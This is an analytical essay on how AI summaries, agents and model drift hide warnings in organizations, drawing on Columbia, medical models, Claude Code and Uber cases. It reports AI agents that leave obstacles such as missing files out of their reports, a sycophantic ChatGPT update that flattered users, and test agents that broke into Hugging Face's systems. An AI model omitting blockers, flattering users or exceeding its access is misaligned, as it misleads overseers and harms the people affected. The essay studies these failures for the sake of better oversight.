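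An employer can make the same choice for its whole staff. Garner Health, a customer that Anthropic mentions, made the automated mode the default for all 550 of its employees. A colleague or a scare might correct a programmer who habitually clicks through prompts, but an employee who joins after the default has changed may never see a prompt, and so has no habit to correct. Anthropic's change followed tests and set a new standard, which makes it closer to Vaughan's sequence than the clicking was. Unlike NASA with its O-rings, however, Anthropic also put another safeguard in place.

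## Structural secrecy when AI systems summarize and filter information

A reviewer who approves an AI agent's change too quickly can still see the whole change. The reviewer's manager usually sees only an account of it, and a senior manager sees an account of that account. Vaughan uses the term "structural secrecy" for the way division of labor, hierarchy and reporting formats hide information, including warnings, from decision-makers without anyone intending it. AI systems have begun to write these accounts and to choose which ones a manager sees.

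### Secrecy without concealment

The Presidential Commission suggested that NASA's middle managers had suppressed information about the O-rings. Vaughan disagreed, because everyone involved knew about the damage. But the people with the power to stop the flights did not know how serious it was.

Under structural secrecy, people report what they think matters in the form the rules require, but recipients still don't learn how serious the problem is. Concealment, by contrast, requires someone who knows that something matters and keeps it from others. An organization can fire someone for a cover-up, but replacing staff doesn't fix structural secrecy, because the new staff will fill in the same forms.

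Specialization is one source of structural secrecy. According to Vaughan's chapter in *NASA Cultures*, top administrators and safety staff depended on the project groups for engineering information about those groups' own work. An outside safety panel was independent, but it inspected only occasionally and heard about a problem only if NASA's engineers had already classified it as serious.

Information gets shorter as it moves up a hierarchy. Before each launch, engineers at the lowest level of review argued for a day over thick packages of charts. The top review covered two pages in ten minutes, and the contradictory data was gone.

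Senior people accept such short versions because they don't have time to read the long ones. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found 5,396 hazards on the shuttle's list of critical items. Of these, 4,222 were in the most serious category, and 3,233 of those had waivers. A manager who spent ten minutes on each waiver would need more than 13 working weeks to read them all. Over a third of the waivers had gone ten years without a review.

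Reporting formats can hide a trend even from someone looking for it. NASA's problem database included foam strikes only if managers had declared them in-flight anomalies, so a search for foam would have returned some of the strikes with no indication that others were missing.

Vaughan was herself misled by a summary. For a time she treated the Commission's 250-page main volume as a primary source. There she read that Leon Ray, a NASA technician, had called the booster design "unacceptable" in a 1977 memo. When she found the memo in the archives, she saw that Ray had called "no change" in the design unacceptable and had listed ways to fix it. The shortened version made him seem to condemn the booster when he was proposing repairs. She eventually worked from more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents, far more than any manager with a launch to approve could read.

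### The Columbia debris assessment

On January 17, 2003, the day after Columbia's launch, engineers saw on film that a large piece of foam had hit the left wing. According to the Board's account, reprinted by Spaceflight Now, Boeing's analysts worked through a holiday weekend and estimated that the foam measured up to 20 by 16 by 6 inches and struck at about 511 miles per hour.

To predict the damage, they used Crater, a mathematical model of how deeply debris penetrates the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. Its developers had calibrated it on pieces of about three cubic inches. The foam, at 1,920 cubic inches, was 640 times as large. (The Board later put the figure at 400.)

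Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile's thickness, which would have exposed the aluminum underneath to the heat of re-entry. The engineers discounted this result. They regarded Crater as "conservative" because it didn't account for the tile's tough lower layer and had overestimated the damage in tests with small pieces. But nobody had tested whether it was still conservative for a piece hundreds of times larger.

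The wing's leading edge was made of a different material, reinforced carbon-carbon. A similar model, calibrated with ice, predicted that a strike at more than 15 degrees would break through it, and in one scenario the foam struck at 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, the analysts judged that the edge would hold. Some engineers were uneasy about this, but the team did no further analysis of the leading edge, where the foam had made the fatal hole.

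The team wanted photographs of the wing in orbit, and managers refused. To get the pictures, the engineers first had to show that the damage was dangerous, which they couldn't do without them. According to a NASA case study (2013), standing procedures required the group to become a "Tiger Team", with defined roles and responsibilities. It was called the Debris Assessment Team instead, and so lacked that status.

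On January 24 the team presented its findings with slides from Boeing. One was titled "Review Of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". The Columbia Accident Investigation Board printed it with a critique by Edward Tufte, a Yale specialist in the presentation of information. Tufte pointed out that "conservatism" referred to the choice of models, but a hurried reader could take it to mean that the tiles were safe. The slide spread 11 short sentences over six levels of headings and bullets. The most important fact was at the bottom, where the engineers gave the foam's volume as 1,920 cubic inches "vs 3 cu in for test" without stating the ratio. Tufte suggested a different title, "Review of Test Data Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models".

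He also counted five uses of "significant" or "significantly", with meanings ranging from barely detectable to fatal. In the line just above the two volumes, the engineers wrote that the flight condition was "significantly outside of test database". Readers had little reason to pay special attention to this fifth use because the word had meant something milder the first four times.

The briefing began at 7:00 a.m. and lasted 40 minutes. So many engineers came that some had to stand in the hallway. The presenters stressed that they did not know exactly where the foam had hit and that they were using Crater to assess a piece far larger than any in its database. They still concluded that their analysis did not show a threat to the flight.

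At 8:00, Don McCormack, who managed the room where engineers supported the mission, summarized the briefing for the Mission Management Team in about three minutes, without charts. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty" about the foam's size, angle and point of impact, but he described Crater only as the official tool for the job. Linda Ham, who chaired the meeting, asked whether no burn-through meant there would be no catastrophic damage, only tiles to replace. McCormack said it did. The official minutes did not mention the foam.

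Tufte's critique, which made the slide famous, explains only part of what went wrong. The engineers gave their caveats aloud at the 7:00 meeting, and the managers at the 8:00 meeting had no slides in front of them, although copies also went around by e-mail. The engineers' own conclusion was reassuring, so even an accurate one-line summary would have reassured Ham. The reasons for doubting that conclusion had been left out, so she had no cause to reconsider the photographs.

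The introduction to *NASA Cultures* argues that engineers were unaware of Crater's limitations because it ran as software. But the engineers wrote the most important limitation on the last line of the slide, so they knew about it, even if they did not grasp how much it undermined their result.

Other warnings stopped at lower levels of the organization. Rodney Rocha, NASA's chief engineer for the heat protection system, wrote an e-mail about "potentially grave hazards" but never sent it because he did not want to jump the chain of command. This comes close to concealment, since he knew the matter was serious, but he had already raised it with his managers and was deferring to them. At NASA's Langley center, Robert Daugherty simulated landings with two flat tires. He shared his worst results only with his own managers and a few engineers in Houston, while a wider group in Houston received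 the favorable ones.

The Board and a later NASA task group both judged slides unsuitable for engineering reports. In 2006, Tufte's *PowerPoint Does Rocket Science and Better Techniques for Technical Reports* reviewed 33 slides on the redesigned foam. The main presentation still lacked many numbers and units of measurement, though the backup slides had more.

### What an AI summary leaves out

McCormack had sat through the briefing and seen the crowd in the hallway. An AI summary of the same slides would not mention the crowd. It might be more accurate about Crater, since a language model can read every line of a slide, including the last, but it could still leave that line out.

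The best evidence on lost caveats comes from summaries of scientific research. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) had ten AI models write 4,900 summaries of 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading journals. They looked for three ways a summary can broaden a finding: turning a result about some patients into a statement about patients in general, putting a past result into the present tense, and turning a finding into a recommendation. For example, "The drug lowered blood pressure in 60% of participants" might become "the drug lowers blood pressure".

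Three of the models, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B, overgeneralized in 26–73% of cases, depending on the model and the instructions. For the full articles, the researchers also compared the AI summaries with ones that experts had written for a medical newsletter. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries as in the experts' (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 7.7), and the experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles.

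Asking the models for accuracy made broad conclusions more common in their summaries. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. Of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of those 100 abstracts, 65 contained one after a plain request and 80 after a request to avoid inaccuracies. Setting the models' temperature, which controls how random their wording is, to zero cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%, but users of an ordinary chat window usually cannot change that setting.

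The measure is strict, since a change of tense counts against a summary even if the broader statement is true, and Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the evidence supported that statement. The newest models they tested date from early 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to those now in use. The fault is not inherent in AI, since summaries by Anthropic's Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals. People made the same kind of error without AI in the Columbia case. Crater had overpredicted damage in tests with small pieces, and calling it "conservative" turned that result into a claim about Crater in general.

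Leaving out an anomaly is harder to catch than broadening a claim. Suppose a maintenance log has 99 routine entries and one about an odd vibration. The summary "Routine maintenance, no major faults" correctly describes 99% of the log, so a test that scored summaries by how much of the text they covered would rate it highly. Asking for the main points can make this omission more likely, because an unexplained anomaly is rarely a main point.

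Tone is also a clue to how far to trust a report, since a listener can notice when people hesitate or contradict themselves. When McCormack told Ham that there could be significant tile damage, she asked, "What do you mean by that?", and he admitted that an entire tile might be missing. AI summaries tend to be equally fluent whether the file behind them is thorough or thin. A manager can question the AI too, and with the whole file available it may give a fuller answer than McCormack could without his charts, but the manager has to think to ask how large the test pieces were.

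Ranking can keep a warning from being summarized at all. Software might score 1,000 incident reports a week, with managers reading only the top 50. If the scores depended on how much harm similar events had done, foam strikes would have ranked near the bottom before the Columbia accident, because foam had never brought down a shuttle. The O-ring signals would not have scored much better. Vaughan describes some as mixed, because several flights without damage followed a fix, and others as weak, because the damage seemed to have a cause that was unlikely to recur.

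### Agents that report on their own work

NASA's overseers relied on the project groups to report their own problems. Someone who gives a task to an AI agent is often in the same position, because the agent both does the work and reports on it.

Suppose an agent has to total a company's spending from twelve monthly files and the March file is missing. If it adds up the other eleven and reports the result as the annual total, the number will look normal. The user would have to count the files to find the mistake.

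OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports omissions of this kind. The two new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) treats the problem under the heading "Blocker Deception", which suggests concealment, but the effect of the extra instructions partly suggests structural secrecy. If telling an agent to list obstacles makes it list them, some of the omissions depend on what the report was supposed to contain, much as foam strikes went missing from a database that had no place for them. Training may still have rewarded the models for appearing to have finished, and the instructions may only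 counteract this. A user reading the agent's report cannot tell which explanation is right.

Long tasks add another layer of summary. A model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, so during a long session it summarizes its earlier work and continues from the summary, a step called compaction. In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI acknowledges that each compaction can drop details "about why a fix failed or how a component behaves". An agent that has lost the reason for a failure may try the same fix again, and it cannot include that reason in its final report. OpenAI had a reason to point out this weakness, since it was introducing a remedy in which the agent keeps notes that outlast each compaction. It gave no figure for how often details are lost.

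### Four layers and one model

Suppose a warning has to pass through four layers of reporting, from an engineer's team up to the board, and each layer independently keeps it with a probability of 0.8. The chance that it reaches the top is 0.8⁴, or 41%, so most warnings are lost even though no layer is especially careless. For 90% of warnings to arrive, each layer would have to keep 97.4% of those it receives. Even this calculation is generous, because it counts a warning as delivered if all that arrives is "a lot of uncertainty."

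If every layer uses the same AI model to write its summary, the layers are no longer independent, because a warning that the model rates as minor in one report will probably get the same rating in the next. The table compares independent layers with the extreme case in which every summary drops the same fifth of warnings.

| Chance that the warning gets through | Independent omissions | Identical omissions |
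|---|---|---|
| Four summaries in a row | 41% | 80% |
| At least one of two separate summaries | 96% | 80% |
| At least one of ten departments' summaries | almost 100% | 80% |

The shared model does better in the first row because a warning that passes one layer passes them all, so about twice as many warnings reach the top. In practice, the figure would be between 41% and 80%, because each layer works from a shorter text than the one before.

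The other two rows show the drawback. A manager who doubts a summary can ask for a second one, and if the omissions are independent, this cuts the risk of missing the warning from 20% to 4%. If the same model writes both, the second may leave out the same warning, and the manager will take the match as confirmation. A similar fault noticed by ten departments would normally be very hard to overlook, but if it is the kind the model leaves out, it will be missing from all ten reports.

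Only measurement can show how close real systems come to the right-hand column. Peters and Chin-Yee found no significant change in the rate of broad conclusions when they gave several models the same abstracts again, so a repeat run is unlikely to be more careful. The calculation depends on whether the same abstracts produced errors each time, which they did not report. They did find large differences between companies' models, which suggests that a different model would be a better check than a second run of the same one.

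People also tend to leave out the same things. Before Columbia, managers at several levels believed that foam was a maintenance problem, so passing a warning through more of them did little to keep it from being dropped. But some people, like Rocha, did not share that belief, and a hierarchy of people will usually include a few who disagree.

### Warnings that AI could carry

AI systems could also reveal the kind of information that NASA's structure kept hidden. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the shuttle program had "a wealth of data tucked away in multiple databases" and no convenient way to combine it. The space centers had used the problem database differently, which ruled out comparisons between them. Only the most expert users could make good use of its waiver section.

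An AI search tool could have let any engineer ask, in plain English, when foam had come off before and what it had hit, and could have searched film reports and e-mails as well as the official database. Monitoring software might also have detected that engineers at two centers were writing to each other about a burn-through while the mission log showed no safety issue. Those e-mails never reached the Mission Management Team because they stayed among the engineers, not because a summary had left them out.

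Search tools can find only what somebody has recorded, and nobody had noticed some of the earlier foam losses. Alerting software can produce far more false alerts than real ones. Suppose it reads 10,000 messages a day, ten of which contain a real warning. If it catches nine of them and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, it will produce about 209 alerts, and only one in 23 will be real. A busy manager would soon stop opening them. But at two minutes each, checking them all would take about seven hours, so one employee with no other duties could do it.

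NASA later showed that this kind of work is feasible. After 2003, new cameras and sensors produced such detailed images of the shuttle in orbit that every mark on its surface became a possible problem. According to a New York Times report quoted by Tufte, on the sixth day of a 13-day flight in 2006, managers announced that they had checked off every item. They could handle the detail because people had the time and the duty to go through it.

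Whether AI hides more warnings than it reveals therefore depends a good deal on what it replaces. An AI summary gives managers a second way to learn about problems if they still hear from the engineers, but if it replaces the 7:00 briefing, they lose the better source. It also matters whether the person who gets an alert can act on it. Mission managers already knew about the foam strike, and one more message might not have changed their minds about the photographs.

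An organization could test how AI affects the flow of warnings by planting realistic ones in low-level reports and counting how many reach a decision-maker with their numbers and doubts intact, first under its old reporting system and then with AI. The test should include faint warnings, since obvious ones will get through either way. It should also count warnings that travel up one department separately from those that cross between departments. AI may well do better than the old system at carrying warnings across departments and worse at carrying them up, in which case a single average would hide both effects. Columbia's managers missed warnings of both kinds. The caveat about Crater was weakened as it was passed up, and the concerns in e-mails between the centers never reached them.

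## When the model changes and the organization changes at the same time

In the earlier examples, reviewers relaxed while the AI's error rate stayed the same, but deployed AI systems also change. Model drift is a change over time in how well a deployed model performs, caused by changes in the world, its users or the model itself. Organizational drift is a gradual change in an organization's practice away from the standards by which people judged it safe. A hospital that watches its software closely will probably notice if the software gets worse, and if the software stays reliable, the hospital can watch it less without much added risk. But if the software gets worse while fewer people are watching, more errors are likely to go unnoticed.

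### How the world moves away from a model

A predictive model learns from past cases, each with some inputs X and an outcome Y. In a hospital, X might be a patient's age, temperature and blood tests, and Y whether the patient developed sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) names three kinds of shift:

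- Covariate shift changes P(X), the mix of inputs. A hospital that opens a geriatric ward sees older patients, but an 80-year-old with given test results is as likely to have sepsis as before.
- Label shift changes P(Y), the overall rate of the outcome. During an outbreak, more patients have sepsis, though those who have it look the same as ever.
- Concept drift changes P(Y|X), the chance of the outcome for given inputs. A new antibiotic might make sepsis rarer among patients with the same test results.

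Label shift can make a model look worse even though it works as before. Suppose software flags 80% of patients who have sepsis and 5% of those who don't. If 10% of patients have sepsis, 64% of the alerts are correct. If only 2% have it, 25% of the alerts are correct, and nurses who find that three out of four alerts are false may stop responding.

Real changes often mix these types. Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organization, used a model with 48 inputs to decide which chronic patients its nurses should contact first. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes how Clalit's monitoring detected a shift in one input, a blood test called LDH. Monitoring P(X) gives an early warning because it doesn't require waiting for patient outcomes. But if a laboratory changes its equipment and all readings rise by a fifth, P(X) and P(Y|X) both shift, because a reading of 250 no longer indicates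 the same level in the blood. According to *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026), the two often shift together in clinical models.

People can easily overstate how fast models get worse. Vela and colleagues found degradation in 91% of 128 combinations of models and datasets, but *High Time for Pathology AI* (2026) warns that this is not the share of pathology tools that will degrade. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (2025) found that a risk algorithm used across the US Veterans Health Administration drifted only slightly between 2016 and 2019. It treats the sudden drift during the pandemic separately.

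The choice of measurement can also hide a decline. One common measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model scores a random patient who has the outcome higher than one who doesn't, with 0.5 being chance. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (2026) ran six years of emergency department records through a model that predicts hospital admissions. The model's average AUC was slightly higher than in training (0.875 against 0.860), but its forecast of the beds needed each day went from almost exact to off by more than seven. This can happen because AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients. Halving every patient's predicted risk would leave the AUC unchanged, but the hospital would prepare half as many beds.

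### When the supplier changes the model

A hospital that runs its own model can at least find out when somebody has changed it. Many organizations instead use a model hosted by a supplier, who can change the model or the software around it at any time.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens. Every hour for more than four months, the researchers sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints (each is one model as one company serves it) and recorded the probabilities each model assigned to possible first words of a reply. A lasting jump in those probabilities means something has changed. The researchers found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and host, and none affected OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The method can't show whether a change made a model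 better or worse. When the researchers asked four of the companies about suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to share details.

A provider can change a model without changing its name. DeepSeek served ten successive releases as "deepseek-chat" over nineteen months, according to *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026). Abraham and Bucknall also found that none of the nine providers they examined lets outsiders verify that the model it serves is the one in its published safety tests.

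One well-documented case is Claude Code in the spring of 2026. In Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company traces users' complaints to three changes:

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default setting for how long the model reasons | March 4 | April 7 |
| Bug that repeatedly deleted earlier reasoning in resumed sessions | March 26 | April 10 |
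| Instruction to keep answers short | April 16 | April 20 |

Anthropic announced the first change inside the product, but most users kept the new default. The bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Once a session had been idle for an hour, every later turn erased the reasons for earlier steps, which made the agent forgetful. Anthropic had tested the instruction on length for weeks without seeing a problem, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation.

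These changes reached different users at different times, and the complaints were at first hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes similar confusion the previous summer.

### Trust that outlasts the version that earned it

Model drift can combine with organizational drift in at least four ways. In the simplest, reviewers keep trusting a model after the supplier has replaced it.

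Suppose a company's AI produces 1,000 outputs a month, ten of them wrong. After a good year, the reviewers read quickly and catch only half of the errors, so five get through. The supplier then installs a new model under the old name, and 30 outputs a month are wrong. If the reviewers carry on as before, they will miss 15 errors. If they went back to catching 80%, as they did when the tool was new, they would miss six. Nine of the ten extra errors get through because the reviewers still work at the pace that the old model justified.

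These numbers are invented, and measuring the effect would take data on reviewers before and after an update. Yu and colleagues' GitHub study provides a hint of the effect, since reviewers grew more lenient toward several agents. Unless those agents had all improved, trust can spread from one company's agent to another's, and it can probably survive an update to the same agent.

### When reviewers' decisions become the labels

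To measure a model's accuracy, an organization needs labels, which record the right answer in each case. The easiest labels to collect are the decisions its reviewers already make, but those labels depend on the model if the reviewers rely on it.

Suppose 100 patients a month have a certain disease. The model finds 90 of them, and reviewers catch 5 of the 10 it missed. Nobody knows about the remaining 5, so the hospital's records contain 95 cases, and the model appears to have found 90 of 95. Two years later, the model finds only 70. The reviewers have come to rely on it and catch 3 of the 30 it missed.

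| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 100 | 100 |
| Cases the model finds | 90 | 70 |
| Missed cases that reviewers catch | 5 | 3 |
| Cases nobody detects | 5 | 27 |
| True sensitivity | 90% | 70% |
| Recorded sensitivity | 90/95 ≈ 95% | 70/73 ≈ 96% |

The dashboard shows a slight improvement, while the number of undetected cases has risen from 5 to 27.

If the model finds a share *m* of cases and reviewers catch a share *r* of the rest, the recorded sensitivity is *m*/(*m* + *r*(1 − *m*)). When reviewers catch nothing, recorded sensitivity is 100% however bad the model is. The dashboard figure is this misleading only because both drifts happened. If reviewers had still caught half of the missed cases, recorded sensitivity would have fallen to 70/85, or 82%, and somebody would probably have asked why. Even if they had caught only four cases instead of three, the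 figure would not have risen.

The one clue in the records is the drop in known cases from 95 to 73, which a manager might misread as the disease becoming rarer. An independent check of a random sample of patients would show that it had not.

Hospitals lose even these labels if they stop human review altogether. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that once software reports normal X-rays on its own, nobody can audit it by comparing its readings with a radiologist's. It suggests that radiologists keep reading a random selection of these X-rays.

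Sepsis prediction software from Epic Systems, which supplies electronic records to many US hospitals, is the best-known example of a label problem in a deployed medical model. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the first version by the time researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 hospitalizations. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reports an AUC of 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026). At the alert threshold the researchers examined, the software missed 67% of sepsis cases, even though it flagged 18% of all hospitalizations. About one in eight flagged hospitalizations involved sepsis.

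The Michigan study does not show drift, because it covered less than a year and did not compare periods. The software may have been this weak at Michigan from the start. The gap between the two AUC figures may come partly from different definitions of sepsis. Epic had defined it by the treatment patients received, according to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, while the researchers used diagnostic criteria. The software also used antibiotics as an input. A model built this way can score well by detecting cases where a doctor already suspects sepsis and an alert is of little use.

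The second version of Epic's sepsis prediction model is better than the first. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version, which ran silently on the same patients. But patients counted as having sepsis only if clinicians had taken a culture and given antibiotics, so the study could not include cases that nobody suspected.

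The same study offers some evidence against the label problem. If clinicians had begun to leave detection to the software, recorded sepsis rates should have fallen after the new version arrived, as known cases do in the example above. The rates stayed in line with earlier ones at all four systems. However, every site already used alerts from the first version, so any such change could have happened years earlier.

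### When predictions change outcomes

A model can also cause its own drift. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies models whose predictions influence what they predict. In the paper's example, a bank's model rates a borrower as risky, so the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes the borrower more likely to default.

They write D(θ) for the distribution of cases that results when people act on a model with parameters θ. An organization that retrains its model fits each version to the data that the last one helped to produce:

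θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimizes the average loss on cases from D(θₜ)

Suppose 10% of a group of borrowers would default at the lowest interest rate, and each percentage point of predicted risk adds 0.2 points to the true risk by making the loan more expensive. If the model predicts 10%, then 12% default. After retraining, it predicts 12% and 12.4% default, and with further retraining both figures settle at 12.5%. Perdomo and colleagues call this point performatively stable, because retraining no longer changes the model. The bank would see a perfectly accurate model, although a quarter more borrowers default than would at the lowest rate.

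"Performative Prediction" proves that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex and small changes to the model have only small effects on the data. Otherwise it may never settle. For example, suppose patients with a certain test result have a 30% risk of dying without treatment and a 10% risk with it, and doctors treat anyone the model scores above 20%. The first model scores these patients at 30%, so doctors treat them and 10% die. A model retrained on those records scores them at 10%, so doctors stop treating them and 30% die. After the next retraining, the score returns to 30% and doctors resume treatment.

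Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated milder versions of this problem in 2023, using 130,000 critical care admissions in New York and Boston. If doctors act on a prediction and save the patient, the record links alarming test results to a good outcome, and later models learn from it, as the University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* explains. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that a simulated model for predicting deaths lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly cleared, after one retraining. A new mortality model lost 8% to 15% when a kidney injury model was already in use. Introducing both models at once in the simulation led each to reduce the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

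Retraining works better when the model has not caused the shift. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (2026) simulated five years of use with real records. Without retraining, the model's AUC fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024, and its daily bed error rose from 2.7 to 10.6. With weekly retraining, the 2024 figures were 0.838 and 1.8. But the simulation replayed old records, so no doctor could have acted on the predictions.

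Outside a simulation, both kinds of shift usually happen together, as *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) argues. If a hospital's death rate falls, the cause may be a good model, a mild winter or both. Vaid recommends that hospitals record which patients' care a prediction influenced. A hospital that treats retraining as routine maintenance and keeps no such record cannot tell whether retraining is correcting its model or making it worse.

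### Workarounds that make faults look normal

People who use a faulty tool every day learn to work around it. Suppose an AI system reads invoices and, for one foreign supplier, always leaves out the 20% tax. The clerks report this twice, hear nothing and start adding the tax by hand. A year later the step is in the training notes for new staff, and nobody thinks of the missing tax as a fault. This comes close to Vaughan's normalization of deviance if the clerks' manager looked at the problem and decided the manual step made it acceptable.

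The workaround keeps the fault out of the error statistics because the final figures are correct. But it works only as long as the fault stays the same. If the vendor fixes the problem without telling anyone, the clerks will add 20% to totals that already include tax. The improvement to the model then leads to an error, and the clerks, who are best placed to catch it, make it by following their training.

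This account also rests on reasoning rather than a study. Workarounds may often do more good than harm, since an organization that stopped work over every software fault would get little done. Wong and colleagues themselves recommend that hospitals silence repeated sepsis alerts, because the new version still produces so many false ones. Unlike the clerks' habit, silencing is an explicit setting that a hospital can reconsider when the software changes.

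### Do the two drifts reinforce each other?

The label calculation shows that model drift and organizational drift can hide each other, but a failing model can also make its reviewers more attentive. In the flight simulator experiments, people stayed more attentive when the software's reliability varied than when it was constant. According to ACP Internist, one hospital temporarily switched off its sepsis alerts during the first wave of COVID-19 after the pattern of alerts changed.

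The speed of a change affects whether reviewers notice it. Suppose an AI makes 20 errors a month and reviewers catch 10 of them. Errors then grow by 5% a month, while the share that reviewers catch shrinks by 5% of its current value each month. After two years, the AI makes about 64 errors a month. Reviewers catch about 9, slightly fewer than at the start, and miss 55. If errors had jumped to 64 overnight, the same reviewers, still catching half, would have caught 32 in the first month. That is more than three times the usual number, and they would have known that something was wrong.

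An update to ChatGPT in April 2025 failed abruptly. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. OpenAI finished releasing it on a Friday, saw by Sunday that its behavior was wrong and began a full rollback on Monday. Before the release, results from automated tests had looked good and a small group of trial users had liked the new version. Some expert testers felt it was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction. OpenAI had also begun using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, and users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. This resembles the label problem, because users' approval had helped shape the model they were then testing.

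The Claude Code episode took much longer to resolve, 47 days from the first change to the last fix. Each change was abrupt, but because they overlapped, the decline looked patchy and uncertain. Users still noticed, and Fortune (2026) was already reporting their anger in mid-April. Anthropic credits users who sent specific examples with making the fixes possible. Programmers could see the agent forget what it was doing, an advantage that many reviewers lack. If a new version began to leave a warning out of its summaries, a manager reading them would not see that it was missing.

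Organizations do not always replace a model they know is poor, either. Wong and colleagues report that more than 100 organizations were still using Epic's original sepsis model in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study. Some may have adjusted it locally or found that it worked better for their own patients. Users can also overreact, since clinicians who discover a model's decline only after it has harmed patients may stop trusting a tool that still does some good.

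The case for reinforcement is therefore strongest when the model changes slowly, users can't see the change, and the organization takes its labels from the same people who rely on the model. No one knows how common that combination is, because measuring it would require tracking a model's true error rate and its reviewers' catch rate in the same workplace for years. Supplier changes with known dates allow a quicker, partial test. Between March 26 and April 10, 2026, Claude Code had a bug that other coding agents did not have. If GitHub reviewers rejected more of its work during those two weeks, relative to other agents' work, the model's failures had made them more careful. If they approved it at the usual rate and more of it later needed repair, they were still judging it by how it had worked before the bug.

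## Uber's 2018 test-car crash and OpenAI's 2026 agent incident

Few accidents involving AI have led to a detailed public investigation. Two that did are the death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car in Arizona in March 2018, and an incident in July 2026 in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In both cases people carried on despite weaknesses that look obvious in hindsight. Weaknesses look obvious after almost any accident, so it helps to decide what would count as evidence of normalization or drift before looking at the facts.

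### What would count for and against each concept

| Concept | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization of deviance | People noticed a departure from their own expectations, examined it and judged it acceptable, and later decisions relied on that judgment | Nobody noticed or examined it, or people treated it as a fault and fixed it |
| Drift into failure | Several small changes, each reasonable at the time, moved practice away from an earlier, safer standard | The safeguard never existed, or one large decision removed it |
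| Structural secrecy | Some people knew of the problem, but the normal division of work and reporting kept its seriousness from those who could have acted | Decision-makers understood the problem and carried on, somebody hid it, or nobody knew |

An accident can fit more than one of these descriptions, or none. A company that starts with too little safety margin and soon has an accident has not drifted, because it was never safer.

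To show drift, an investigator also needs evidence from two or more dates before the accident of how the organization worked. To show normalization, the investigator needs some record, made at the time, of what people thought when they decided to continue.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a modified Volvo SUV driven by Uber's self-driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. The operator was looking down toward her phone until about a second before the crash, and she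 began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

An attentive operator would have had time to stop. The car was about 360 feet away when the software first detected Herzberg, and at the car's speed, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react can stop in under 200 feet on a dry road. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe, and it named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and failure to do enough about automation complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture.

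Several other safeguards might have saved Herzberg, but each was weak or missing that night.

| Safeguard | State on the night of the crash | How it got that way |
|---|---|---|
| Software that recognizes pedestrians | Not designed for people crossing outside a crosswalk | Gap in the original design |
| Emergency braking by Uber's software | Blocked if it could only soften a crash | Design choice |
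| Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking | Switched off, without a full replacement | Design choice |
| Second operator | Gone | One decision, less than five months earlier |
| Supervision of operators | Ineffective | Unclear |
| Formal safety plan and separate safety division | None | Apparently never existed |

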